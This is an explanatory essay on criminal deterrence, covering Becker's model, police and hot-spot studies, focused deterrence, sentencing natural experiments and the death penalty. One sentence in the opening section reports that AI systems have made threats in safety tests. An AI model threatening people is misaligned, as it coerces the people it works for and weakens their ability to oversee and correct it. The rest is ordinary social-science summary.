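# Does the threat of punishment work? Evidence from crime, repression, rulers and AI systems

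## What deterrence is and how its effect is measured

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something by threatening to punish them for it. States threaten thieves with prison, dictatorships threaten demonstrators with arrest or worse, and governments threaten one another with war. In safety tests, AI systems have made threats too. People have long argued about how well such threats work, and most of the measured evidence comes from crime, where police and courts keep records of offences and penalties. In *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin (1998) dated the first sustained attempts to test the idea to the 1960s.

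Compellence, unlike deterrence, means making someone do something, or stop doing something, by threatening to punish them if they refuse. A sign warning of a guard dog deters, while a robber who demands a wallet compels. People who obey the sign carry on as before, so nobody can tell whether it influenced them, but the robber and the victim both know why the wallet was handed over. Criminologists do not always make this distinction. Nagin's later review, *Deterrence*, and the National Academies' *The Crime Prevention Effects of Incarceration* both count among the best studies of deterrence an experiment in which courts threatened to jail people who had not paid their fines, although strictly speaking that threat was meant to compel payment.

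Punishment can also reduce crime without deterring anyone. A burglar in prison cannot break into houses, an effect criminologists call incapacitation. Rehabilitation changes what an offender wants or is able to do, for instance through job training or addiction treatment.

General deterrence is the effect of a threatened punishment on everyone who might offend. Specific deterrence is the effect of punishment on the later behaviour of the person punished. Nagin warns that, despite the name, the experience of punishment may make people more likely to offend again.

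### Certainty, severity and celerity

People have believed for millennia that fear of punishment deters people. According to *Getting Deterrence Right* (Mears and Stafford, 2025), the Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria first stated this idea formally in the eighteenth century, followed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Both men abhorred punishment that did nothing to prevent crime.

They distinguished three properties of a threatened punishment. Certainty is the probability that punishment follows an offence; in most studies it means the probability of being caught. Severity is the size of the punishment, such as the length of a sentence. Celerity is how soon punishment follows the act. Beccaria put certainty first, writing that what curbs crime is "not the cruelty of punishments, but their infallibility". *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of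 Deterrence* (Entorf, 2012) quotes Bentham's first rule for setting penalties, which was that the punishment must at least outweigh the profit of the offence.

Researchers have since paid less attention to celerity, or how quickly punishment follows the offense, partly because theory doesn't clearly predict its effect. People would rather pay a fine later, but someone facing prison may reasonably want to get it over with.

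The certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities of several steps. Someone has to report the crime, the police have to make an arrest, a prosecutor has to win a conviction and a judge has to pass sentence. In the United States, according to the National Academies, victims report only about half of all crimes, and the police make roughly one arrest for every five burglaries reported to them. If burglary victims report at the average rate, the chance of arrest is about one in ten per burglary, and the chance of being convicted and sentenced is lower still.

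### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of an offender's choice in 1968. In the model, which Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, presents again in book form, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Utility is the economist's word for how much an outcome is worth to someone. Expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability. For an offence it is

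EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is what the offender gets from the offence (Becker includes psychological rewards as well as money), f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the person's utility function. On this account offenders have the same basic motives as other people and differ only in their costs and benefits.

Suppose a person can gain 200 from an offence that carries a fine of 1,500, with a 0.1 chance of being caught, and keeps the 200 either way. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, compares the gain with an expected fine of 0.1 × 1,500 = 150 and offends, because the offence yields 50 on average. Doubling either the chance of being caught to 0.2 or the fine to 3,000 raises the expected fine to 300. The offence then loses 100 on average, so the person abstains. For a risk-neutral offender, the certainty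 and severity of punishment are therefore interchangeable.

For a risk-averse person they are not, because losing 3,000 hurts more than twice as much as losing 1,500. Doubling the fine should therefore have more effect than doubling the chance. The last column of the table shows this for someone with savings of 3,000 whose utility is the square root of the money they have left, a common textbook way to represent risk aversion.

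| Choice | Chance of being caught | Fine | Expected cost | Average net gain | Expected utility if risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | – | – | 0 | 0 | 54.8 |
| Offend, original terms | 0.1 | 1,500 | 150 | +50 | 55.0 |
| Offend, chance doubled | 0.2 | 1,500 | 300 | −100 | 53.5 |
| Offend, fine doubled | 0.1 | 3,000 | 300 | −100 | 52.3 |

This person would only just choose to offend on the original terms. Either change is enough to stop them, but doubling the fine makes offending less attractive than the other change does. Becker showed that risk-averse people respond more to the size of the punishment, while people who like risk respond more to its probability.

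The model implies that if offenders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, a state could save money by catching hardly anyone and imposing ruinous fines on the few it does catch, because catching people is expensive and collecting a fine costs almost nothing. Becker saw this tendency in the English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which combined severe penalties with a low chance of capture.

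Becker's model also yields a testable prediction. If offenders dislike risk, harsher penalties should deter them more than an equal percentage increase in the chance of being caught. People with experience of the courts told Becker's generation that the chance of being caught matters more, and most later reviewers have agreed. Becker answered that offenders must, on balance, like risk. This makes the model consistent with their view but explains little, because he inferred the taste for risk from the same response that it is supposed to explain.

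Certainty can also matter more than severity for a simpler reason, which doesn't require offenders to enjoy a gamble. Nagin points out that arrest itself has consequences, such as the censure of family and friends or the loss of economic standing, whatever a court does afterwards. Suppose that shame and lost work make up 1,100 of the 1,500 in the example, and the fine only 400. Doubling the fine then raises the expected cost from 150 to 190, and the offence is still worthwhile for a risk-neutral person. Doubling the chance of arrest raises the expected cost to 300, as before.

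### Why simple comparisons mislead

Crime affects punishment, so deterrence can't be measured simply by comparing crime in places that have many police or long sentences with crime in places that do not. A city with a lot of robbery tends to hire more officers, which can make police look useless or even harmful in such a comparison. The comparison can also exaggerate deterrence. Nagin's 1998 review notes that a rise in crime may overwhelm the courts' capacity to process cases, in which case weak punishment would look like the cause of crime when it was the result.

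Elasticities, the usual unit in this research, show the size of this problem most clearly. An elasticity is the percentage change in offending for a 1 per cent change in police, certainty or severity; some researchers also calculate one for the imprisonment rate. The National Academies describe an analysis of 48 US states from 1971 to 2001 in which the same data gave different elasticities under different assumptions. On the assumption that crime has no effect on imprisonment, the elasticity was −0.07, meaning that 1 per cent more imprisonment went with 0.07 per cent less crime. On the assumption that each 1 per cent rise in crime raises imprisonment by 0.15 per cent, the elasticity was −0.18, although chance alone could account for that estimate.

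Prison adds a difficulty of its own. When a state imprisons more people and crime falls, the cause may be fear or it may simply be the prisoners' absence, and a single figure for the total effect cannot separate them. Timing sometimes can. In Florida penalties jump on a person's eighteenth birthday, when cases move to the adult courts. The economists David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a drop in offending at exactly that age, measured in days or weeks. Longer sentences take time to keep extra people off the streets, whereas fear should work at once. (They found a very small drop that could easily have been chance.)

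A new law may also fail to change the threat. Several studies of laws calling for longer sentences for crimes committed with guns found no clear deterrent effect, but the National Academies point out that in those cases the courts had not imposed longer sentences.

One way around the two-way problem is to find a natural experiment, an event that changes policing or punishment for reasons unrelated to crime. In September 1944 German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Nagin recounts that crime rose immediately. Street crimes such as robbery, which visible police help to control, rose sharply, while fraud changed less. The Germans were not responding to the robbery rate, so crime cannot have caused the change in policing. Other things may have been driving crime up in an occupied country, but it is not obvious why general wartime disorder would have affected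 robbery so much more than fraud.

Other natural experiments are less conclusive. When Italy released a group of prisoners early, they faced serving the rest of their sentences if they reoffended. Researchers found that each 10 per cent increase in this prospective sentence led to 7.4 per cent fewer convictions, an elasticity of −0.74. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving noted that the people with less time left to serve had also spent longer in Italy's overcrowded prisons, which may itself have made them more likely to reoffend.

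An elasticity usually describes the effect of a small change from the current position. The removal of all police in Denmark tested something closer to absolute deterrence, which is the effect of having any penalty or enforcement at all. Marginal deterrence is the additional effect of a harsher penalty or a few more officers. Nagin illustrated the difference in 1998 with two curves relating crime to punishment. Both show the same crime rate with no punishment and the same rate at the current level of punishment. Beyond that level, one curve keeps falling and the other is nearly flat. Abolishing punishment would increase crime by the same amount on either curve, but harsher punishment would reduce crime substantially only on the first.

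Nagin was convinced that the criminal justice system as a whole deters a great deal of crime. He thought this conclusion had limited value for policy because governments mostly choose between incremental changes. He also cautioned reformers that if harsher sentences have little effect, it does not follow that milder ones would too.

### Three meanings of "reliably"

Nagin wrote in a 2013 essay that the sizes of deterrent effects "range from none to seemingly very large". The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice, quotes the essay in *Five Things About Deterrence*. Whether this range makes threats reliable depends on what "reliable" means.

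Saying that a threat works can mean that it changes behaviour on average. The evidence for this is fairly favourable, at least for some kinds of threat. Durlauf and Nagin saw overwhelming evidence of substantial deterrent effects across a range of contexts. But Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, called the evidence mixed, with considerable support for an effect of police and far less for an effect of harsher sanctions.

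The claim that the effect holds across settings is a stronger one. The effect of extra police in a given city depends on how the city deploys them, among other things, and may be well above or below the average across cities. The deterrent effect also seems to depend on the offence. Entorf describes a meta-analysis of 700 studies containing 7,822 estimates. It compared t-values, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from statistical noise, not how large it is. A t-value beyond about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The median was −2.2 for speeding and −2.1 for tax evasion, but zero for both manslaughter and drug dealing. Some of the variation came from the researchers' methods, as the average t-value ranged from −0.5 to −2.3 depending on which other influences on crime they controlled for.

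The most demanding meaning is that the threat alone predicts who complies. This is doubtful even where the average effect is large. In one study that the National Academies cite, 32 per cent of US state prisoners said they had been high on drugs at the time of their crime. At the other extreme, many people would not steal even if it were legal. Entorf notes that deterrence requires a "deterrable" group between these extremes. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 80 would never offend, 10 would offend whatever the penalty, and 10 would offend only if there were none. The threat of punishment then cuts the number of offenders from 20 to 10, which is a very large effect by the standards of this research. But it changes the behaviour of only ten people, and knowing that the threat exists doesn't help identify them.

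## How far a higher chance of being caught reduces offending

### Police numbers

Until the 1990s, most researchers who compared police numbers with crime rates found no sign that police reduced crime. In 1996 Thomas Marvell and Carlisle Moody reviewed 36 such studies. Only 10 linked more police with less crime of any type, while 15 linked more police with more crime, according to *Police numbers and crime rates* (2011), a review for the police inspectorate of England and Wales. The likely reason is that places hire more police when they have more crime.

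The economist Steven Levitt tried to get around this problem in 1997. Police hiring in the United States rises and falls with the electoral calendar, so he used the timing of elections for mayor and governor to isolate changes in police numbers that crime had not caused. He concluded that police reduced violent crime in 59 large cities. Five years later Justin McCrary found an error in Levitt's calculations. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) reports that once McCrary corrected the error, the remaining effect could easily have been chance.

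Later studies with stronger methods have consistently found that police reduce crime, but their estimates of the effect vary widely. Chalfin and McCrary report elasticities of roughly −0.1 to −1, depending on the study and the type of crime. A city that enlarges its police force by 10 per cent could therefore expect roughly 1 to 10 per cent less crime.

In *The Effect of Police on Crime*, Chalfin and McCrary's own estimate of the elasticity was about −0.5 for medium and large US cities between 1960 and 2010. They weighted each offence by its cost to society, so a murder counts for far more than a stolen bicycle. They thought the main obstacle to measuring the effect was errors in the police counts, rather than the influence of crime on hiring. McCrary (2018) called the error in the recorded year-to-year changes "shockingly high". If a city's records show 50 extra officers in a year when it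 hired none, the recorded increase will have no effect on crime, and a researcher who trusts the records will conclude that police make no difference. Errors like this pull the estimated elasticity towards zero.

The same estimates suggest that police reduce violent crime by a larger percentage than property crime. The result is controversial because a murderer in a rage seems less likely than a car thief to think about arrest. But city-wide figures also include the effect of incapacitation, which may account for some of the fall in violence.

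In the 1960s and 1970s researchers tried to measure the certainty of punishment more directly, by dividing the number of people sent to prison by the number of recorded crimes. States with a higher ratio had less crime. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, explain that mistakes in counting crime can produce this pattern on their own. For example, two cities of the same size might each have 1,000 burglaries a year and send 50 burglars to prison. If the police record 800 burglaries in the first city and 500 in the second, the first appears to punish 6.25 per cent of its burglaries and the second 10 per cent. The second also appears to have less burglary, although the cities differ only in how many burglaries the police record.

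### Police presence

On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the Argentine government ordered 24-hour police protection for every Jewish and Muslim institution in the country. Because the guards were placed where terrorists might attack, regardless of how common theft was there, Di Tella and Schargrodsky could measure how a visible police officer affects car theft.

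They obtained police records of car thefts from April to December 1994 for 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods. Thirty-seven of the blocks contained a guarded building. They compared the change in thefts on these blocks with the change on blocks more than two blocks away from any guard. Comparing changes removes the effect of any permanent difference between the blocks and of any trend that affected all of them.

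From August to December, thieves stole an average of 0.108 cars a month from each distant block, or a little more than one a year. The guards reduced thefts on their own blocks by 0.081 a month, or 75 per cent of that average. The reduction was smaller on blocks that already had a bank, a public building or a petrol station, presumably because thieves already had some reason to avoid them.

To turn this into an elasticity, Di Tella and Schargrodsky estimated that the average block in one of the neighbourhoods previously had 0.31 officers at any given time. A permanent guard raised that to one, an increase of about 223 per cent. Dividing the 75 per cent fall in theft by this increase gives an elasticity of about −0.33. If only 60 per cent of the officers on duty were out on patrol, the increase was larger and the elasticity is only −0.17. Theft fell so much mainly because the increase in police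 was so large. Guarding a block cost about $3,400 a month in wages and prevented the theft of about $680 worth of cars, although the guards were there to stop bombers.

This evidence separates deterrence from incapacitation better than city-wide figures can. Car thefts fell only on blocks where a guard was standing, but they should have fallen on every block if the police had reduced theft by locking up thieves.

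Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, a re-examination of the same data, doubted that the guards had deterred anyone. Thieves could have stolen cars around the corner instead. The police had also moved more than a third of the roughly 200 officers in one neighbourhood to guard duty, which could have thinned ordinary patrols, and parking bans outside the guarded buildings may have left fewer cars to steal. Di Tella and Schargrodsky had considered the last two points. They had heard from officials that officers from desk jobs and the mounted police filled the gaps in ordinary patrols, and had measured the parking bans, which covered about 11 per cent of the space on guarded blocks.

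To test whether thieves had moved, Donohue and colleagues divided the unguarded blocks into near ones, up to three blocks from a guard, and far ones. They compared blocks only with others in the same neighbourhood that had identical records of theft before the attack. Thefts on the near blocks rose by about 0.06 per block per month. The guarded blocks had no fewer thefts than the far ones.

This comparison also has problems. It includes only 21 guarded blocks, and 15 of them had no recorded car thefts between April and the bombing, so guards could hardly reduce thefts there. Thefts on the near blocks rose by about 13 a month in total, but all the guarded blocks in the data had together been losing only about four cars a month, so thieves moving around the corner can explain only a small part of the increase. Some of the near blocks may have been returning to normal after an unusually quiet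 few months, although Donohue and colleagues point out that the far blocks should then have done the same. They drew no firm conclusion. From the two analyses, I conclude only that the guards probably kept thieves away from the buildings they stood outside, and that it is uncertain whether Buenos Aires had fewer car thefts as a result.

Randomised trials give better evidence, because the researchers decide by lot where the extra police go. Most of these trials concern hot spots, small places such as a street corner or block with far more crime than their surroundings. Nagin, Solow and Lum describe the first such trial in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled police patrols at some hot spots and left others as they were, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. By 2012, 20 of 25 tests of hot-spot policing,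 not all of them randomised, had shown significant reductions in crime.

The first trial's result is equivalent to an elasticity of about −0.06 to −0.13, at the bottom of the range for police numbers. But doubling the patrols at a few street corners takes far fewer officers than doubling a police force. There is weaker evidence for spreading patrols across a whole city. An experiment in Kansas City in the 1970s found no evidence that more random patrol reduced crime, but it was too flawed to show that patrols are useless.

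### Preventing an offence and making an arrest

Nagin explains these results by distinguishing two jobs that police do. An officer standing on a corner acts as a sentinel, whose presence makes a theft unlikely to succeed and threatens the thief with arrest. An officer who investigates a theft and arrests the thief acts as an apprehension agent. This officer gets involved only after deterrence has failed, and can at most discourage later offences by the thief or by others who hear about the arrest.

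Nagin and colleagues turned this idea into a model of how an offender picks a target. The offender goes ahead if

G − p × s × S − C > K

where G is the gain, p is the chance of arrest, s is the chance that an arrest leads to punishment, S is the cost of that punishment, C covers other costs such as a victim fighting back, and K is the smallest profit worth the trouble. Rearranging this gives the highest risk of arrest the offender will accept:

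p < (G − C − K) / (s × S)

Suppose a thief can gain 200, expects other costs of 20 and wants a profit of at least 30. Half of arrests lead to punishment, and the punishment is as bad as losing 2,000, so the expected loss from an arrest is 1,000. The thief will then accept any risk of arrest below 150 / 1,000, or 15 per cent. A patrol that raises the risk at a house from 12 to 17 per cent will deter the thief, but one that raises it from 5 to 10 per cent won't. Patrols spread thinly over a city may raise the risk a little everywhere without raising it above the limit at many targets, which helps to explain why concentrated patrols do better.

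The model also shows why the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve, is a poor measure of deterrence. Thieves avoid the targets where they would probably get caught, so the crimes that do happen are disproportionately hard to solve. A police force could therefore prevent a lot of crime and still have a low clearance rate.

These studies varied the number or position of police officers, but not the chances of conviction or imprisonment after arrest. Nagin therefore refined Beccaria's principle, arguing that the evidence supports a deterrent effect from the certainty of apprehension, but not from the certainty of all the consequences that may follow.

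Even the evidence that arrests deter crime is thin. People who are arrested tend to raise their estimate of the risk of being caught, which could deter them later. But researchers found that police were no more likely to catch offenders when they responded faster to emergency calls, probably because most people call well after the offender has left. When police solve a crime, it is usually because they caught someone at the scene or found an eyewitness who could identify the offender, so better detective work may do little to raise the risk that a thief faces. The case that policing deters crime rests mostly on officers whom offenders can see.

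### Focused deterrence

Focused deterrence, also called "pulling levers", directs the threat at a few named people, because a small number of people, often gang members, commit a large share of a city's crime.

In a typical programme against gang shootings, police and probation officers first work out which groups are responsible for most of the violence. They call members of those groups to a meeting, or visit them at home, and warn them that if anyone in a group shoots someone, the authorities will act against the whole group. Social workers offer help with jobs, housing or addiction, and local people such as clergy or the parents of victims ask the members to stop the shootings. The police then watch the groups. After the next shooting, they use every legal means against the group responsible, such as outstanding warrants, drug charges and strict enforcement of probation, and tell the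 other groups why. The police couldn't do this to every offender in the city at once, so the programme has to focus on a small number of groups.

The evidence for these programmes has grown. *The Effects of "Pulling Levers" Focused Deterrence Strategies on Crime*, an early systematic review, covered ten evaluations. Nine reported significant reductions in crime, but none of the ten was a randomised trial. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) included 24 evaluations, and again none was randomised. Twelve concerned gangs and other criminal groups, nine open-air drug markets and three high-risk individuals. All were from the United States except one from Scotland.

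*Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) brings the total to 50 evaluations, including nine randomised trials. Crime fell by 23 per cent relative to the comparison groups across all 50 evaluations, and by 16 per cent in the randomised trials alone.

The lower figure is probably the safer one to use. Cities often start such a programme after an unusually violent period, when violence might have fallen anyway, so comparing them with calmer cities would overstate the programme's effect. Random assignment avoids this problem. The gap might also reflect differences between the programmes. The largest reductions came from efforts against gun violence by gangs, which are hard to test with random assignment because the gangs in a city know and fight one another. If the randomised trials included fewer of these efforts, their average reduction would be smaller for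 that reason alone.

Nobody yet knows how much of the effect comes from the threat. The programmes combine it with help and community pressure, usually for the same people at the same time, so when shootings fall, researchers cannot tell which of them mattered. The new review calls for more research on this.

Hot-spot policing reduces crime without offering anyone a job, so the threat plausibly contributes something here too. The help may also matter, since Chalfin and McCrary found considerable evidence that crime responds to attractive legal work, which some of the social services try to provide. The 2019 review found that the benefits tended to spread to other groups with social ties to the targeted ones. Perhaps those groups heard about the threat, but a gang that stops shooting for any reason also gives its rivals less to avenge. When the police carry out the threat, they also take some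 of the most violent people off the streets, so part of the effect may be incapacitation.

The threat and the community pressure are also hard to separate in principle, because a threat against the whole group creates some of that pressure by giving each member a reason to restrain the others. A trial could still be useful if it gave some people the warning alone and others the same warning with an offer of help.

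### What the authorities can detect

Extra enforcement matters less where an offence is already almost certain to be detected. Taxes are the clearest example. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment with over 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

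The audits showed that evasion was close to zero for income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the authority, but substantial for income that only the taxpayers themselves reported. The difference can be explained by the risk of being caught. If an employee understates a salary, the authority can detect it by checking the employer's figure, but it has no such figure for a plumber who takes payment in cash.

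Employees might simply be more honest than people who run a business. But letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported income, so at least some of those who hid income were responding to the risk of detection. The letters had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was almost nothing left to declare. Employees' lack of response therefore doesn't show that they don't care about punishment, because their employers' reports had already made cheating pointless.

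### Whether crime moves or returns

If a patrol only drives thieves from one street to the next, it protects the first street without reducing crime. Criminologists call this displacement, and it seems to be less common than one might expect. The successful tests among the 25 of hot-spot policing showed no evidence that crime had moved to adjacent places. Braga and colleagues concluded in 2019 that, with focused deterrence, crime in neighbouring areas was more likely to fall than to rise.

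An offender is probably more likely to move if an equally good target is easy to find. Car thieves have many targets. In the months before the Buenos Aires bombing, thieves had stolen a car on or at the corner of 51 per cent of the blocks in the data, so a thief who saw a guard had plenty of alternatives. A drug dealer who leaves a busy corner, by contrast, may lose customers.

A sceptic can reply that researchers mostly look for displacement to nearby areas and within the same kind of crime, so they could miss a thief who crosses the city or gives up stealing cars for fraud. The police can also cause a kind of displacement themselves, because guarding one place takes officers away from another. Donohue and colleagues note that street crime in London peaked in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the police had moved officers to protect possible terrorist targets. The timing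 alone does not show that the move caused the peak, but it is what one would expect if the move had left other streets exposed.

The effect of a crackdown may also fade as offenders find out what the police are doing. Something like this happened on a small scale in Buenos Aires, where thefts also fell one block away from the protected buildings in August, the first full month with guards. That effect disappeared in later months. Di Tella and Schargrodsky suspected that thieves had needed time to notice that the guards never left their posts. On the guarded blocks, the effect stayed constant until the records end in December.

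This suggests that a crackdown will lose its effect some time after the extra officers leave, when offenders notice the change. Police could in principle exploit the delay by moving short bursts of patrol from place to place, so that the fear outlasts each visit. How well this works over several years is much less clear. McCrary stresses that the published police elasticities describe the short run, and that estimating the long-run effect would require much stronger assumptions. Braga and colleagues report persistent problems with keeping focused deterrence programmes going and running them as designed. If violence returns after such a programme lapses, the people it targeted may still fear punishment as much as before but have noticed that nobody is threatening them any more.

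## How far harsher penalties reduce offending

A legislature can lengthen sentences by amending the criminal code, which is much easier than raising the chance of being caught. To test whether longer sentences deter crime, researchers need similar groups of people who are all free to offend but face different penalties. Natural experiments in California, Florida and Italy come close to this.

### California, Florida and Italy

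Under California's 1994 three-strikes law, a strike is a conviction for a serious or violent felony. Anyone with two strikes who commits another felony of any kind faces 25 years to life and must serve 80 per cent of the sentence before parole. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) relies on the fact that trial outcomes depend partly on luck. It compares released prisoners who had two strikes with others who had also been tried twice for serious or violent felonies but were convicted of a lesser offence at one of the trials. Both groups were out of prison, so incapacitation could not explain a difference in their later offending.

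The threat of a third strike reduced offending by about 20 per cent. But the expected sentence had risen from about 5 years to more than 21, an increase of over 300 per cent, so the elasticity of offending with respect to sentence length is only about −0.07. People with one strike may have differed from those with two in other ways, such as having committed less serious offences or had better lawyers. To check for this, Helland and Tabarrok made the same comparison in states without a three-strikes law, where a second strike carried no such threat.

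*The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009) studied the jump in penalties at age 18 in Florida. It tracked new arrests each week among 64,073 people who had been arrested at least once before turning 17. At 18, the expected time in custody after an arrest rose by about 230 per cent, but arrests fell by only about 1.8 per cent. The margin of error allows for a fall of up to 11 per cent, but even that would make the elasticity of arrests with respect to expected custody time only about −0.05.

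Police could have hidden a real drop in offending at 18 by releasing 17-year-olds and arresting 18-year-olds for the same offense. Lee and McCrary therefore counted only serious crimes, such as robbery and burglary, for which an officer is unlikely to release a suspect just for being young.

The Italian study found a much stronger response. In July 2006 the Italian parliament took three years off most prisoners' sentences to relieve overcrowding, and almost 22,000 people left prison on 1 August. Under the pardon, anyone who committed a new crime within five years and received more than two years for it would also have to serve the time the pardon had cancelled. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different threats because one had entered prison later and had more time left to serve.

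Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, followed 20,950 of these people for seven months, during which 11.5 per cent returned to prison. Each additional month of cancelled sentence lowered the chance of return by 0.16 percentage points. To express this as an elasticity, they assumed that a new crime would bring the same sentence as the old one (39 months on average) plus the cancelled time (14.5 months on average). One more month therefore raises the expected punishment by about 1.9 per cent and lowers the reoffending rate by about 1.4 per cent (0.16 points out of 11.5). Dividing the second change by the first gives the elasticity of −0.74. Drago and colleagues estimated a smaller elasticity for a full year, between −0.43 and −0.47.

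| Place | Change in expected punishment | Change in offending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than +300% | About −20% | About −0.07 |
| Florida | About +230% | About −1.8% | About −0.01 |
| Italy, over seven months | +1.9% for each extra month | −1.4% for each extra month | −0.74 |

Measured this way, Italy is the outlier. California's law had a visible effect mainly because the increase in punishment was so large.

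The threats in California and Italy were also more personal than the one in Florida. A Californian with two strikes had been through both convictions, and a released Italian could count the months left on his own sentence. In Florida, the penalty rose when a person turned 18, and nobody had to tell them. Lee and McCrary cite interviews suggesting that young people with an arrest record know that adult courts are harsher, but they may not know how much harsher. Age seems less likely to explain the difference in response, since Drago and colleagues found that younger Italians responded about as much as older ones, although few people in their study can have been as young as 18.

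Drago and colleagues' estimate of −0.74 overstates deterrence if, as Coefficient Giving suggested, the extra time that some of the Italians had already spent in prison made them more likely to reoffend. Drago and colleagues cite research in which longer time served had no effect on reoffending or reduced it. If that was true of the Italians, the estimate is accurate or understates deterrence. They also found no sign that the threat deterred people with relatively long original sentences.

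### Why doubling a long sentence adds little

A prison sentence, unlike a fine, takes years to collect, and most people care less about the distant future than about the present. Economists call this discounting. Suppose a person gives each year in prison 0.8 times the weight of the year before. The felt cost of a sentence of n years, measured in first-year equivalents, is then

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / 0.2

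A ten-year prison sentence feels 4.46 times as severe as a one-year sentence, and a twenty-year sentence feels 4.94 times as severe. Doubling the sentence from ten years to twenty therefore adds only 11 per cent to its felt severity. No sentence, however long, can feel more than five times as severe as a one-year sentence.

| Sentence | Felt cost | Felt cost if doubled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
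| 1 year | 1.00 | 1.80 | 80% |
| 5 years | 3.36 | 4.46 | 33% |
| 10 years | 4.46 | 4.94 | 11% |
| 20 years | 4.94 | 5.00 | 1% |

Becker predicted that risk-averse offenders respond more to the severity of punishment than to its certainty. For long prison sentences, this prediction can be reversed if offenders give less weight to later years. If each year in prison counts 20 per cent less than the one before, a 10 per cent chance of a ten-year sentence is an expected punishment equivalent to 0.45 of the first year. Doubling the chance raises this to 0.89, while doubling the sentence raises it only to 0.49. Offenders would then respond more to certainty even if they don't enjoy risk.

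The size of this effect depends on how patient offenders are. If they give each year of a sentence 95 per cent of the weight of the year before, which Lee and McCrary treat as standard, doubling a ten-year sentence would make it feel 60 per cent worse. Lee and McCrary suspect that many offenders are far less patient, and note that more than 60 per cent of people arrested in Miami and Fort Lauderdale in 2000 tested positive for drugs.

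Discounting can explain much of the Californian result. If offenders give each year in prison 0.8 times the weight of the year before, raising a sentence from 5 years to more than 21 makes it seem about 48 per cent more severe, even though it is over 300 per cent longer. A 20 per cent fall in offending then looks like a fairly strong response.

Impatience explains Florida less well, because the sentences there were short. Lee and McCrary assume that expected custody rose from about 63 days to 207, and a person who gives next year 0.8 times the weight of this one would give that increase nearly its full weight. With standard patience, their model predicts that arrests would have fallen by more than 90 per cent. To reduce the predicted fall to 11 per cent, they had to assume that people give tomorrow only 71 per cent of the weight of today. A day in prison a week from now would then count for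 about 9 per cent as much as one today.

Impatience on this scale seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The released Italians responded to the threat of extra months on top of a new sentence of more than two years, which people that impatient would have ignored. Lee and McCrary acknowledge that their model may be too restrictive, and that young offenders may greatly underestimate the risks and penalties they face.

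### When a lesser crime carries the highest penalty

Harsher penalties for one crime can also weaken the deterrent against a worse one. Suppose a robber has a 40 per cent chance of going to prison if he leaves a witness alive, and a 20 per cent chance if he kills her. If robbery carries 5 years and murder 20, killing the witness raises his expected sentence from 2 years to 4. If robbery also carries 20 years, killing her lowers it from 8 years to 4. The longer sentence for robbery may prevent some robberies, but it gives those who still rob a reason to kill witnesses.

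Economists also use the term "marginal deterrence" more narrowly, for the restraint that comes from the gap between the penalties for a lesser and a more serious crime. A state that wants to preserve this restraint can't punish every serious crime with the maximum. Discounting makes the problem worse, since 40 years for murder would hardly feel different from 20 for robbery to someone who gives little weight to distant years.

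Three-strikes laws create this situation on purpose, because a third felony can bring life imprisonment even if it is fairly minor. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *Lethal effects of three strikes*, linked the laws to an increase in murders, as the argument predicts. They also gave reasons to doubt that the laws deterred much crime. Most of the laws applied to few offenders, who might not have known about them at first, and all but one of the states already let judges give repeat offenders long sentences. But these points make the link with murder harder to explain, because a law that few criminals face or know about should not drive many of them to kill witnesses.

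### The death penalty

Researchers have argued longest about the death penalty. After the US Supreme Court allowed executions to resume in 1976, many studies compared murder rates between states or over time. Some concluded that each execution saved many lives, others that executions increased murder, and others that they made no difference. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed these studies and concluded that they were "not informative about whether capital punishment decreases, increases, or has no effect" on homicide.

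The committee first objected that the studies ignored the alternative punishment. Even in the states that execute the most people, most convicted murderers get a long prison sentence, often life without parole. Policymakers therefore need to know how much more the threat of execution deters murder than the threat of prison alone. States whose political culture favours executions may also impose longer prison terms, so a study that leaves out prison terms could attribute their effect to the death penalty.

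The second objection was to the studies' assumptions about what potential murderers believe. Most of the studies that compared states assumed that potential murderers respond to the actual risk of execution, but even researchers disagree about how to calculate it. Only 15 per cent of people sentenced to death in the US since 1976 had been executed by the time of the review, and courts had overturned many of the other sentences. Different measures of the risk gave different results, and the committee saw no basis for choosing among them. Other studies tested whether murders changed when the number of executions departed from its trend, but did not explain why potential murderers would keep track of that trend.

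The studies also needed strong assumptions to produce any single estimate. Many assumed, for example, that differences in punishment between states were effectively random, or that every state would respond to the death penalty the same way. The committee stressed that its conclusion favoured neither side, because a lack of evidence for deterrence is not evidence against it.

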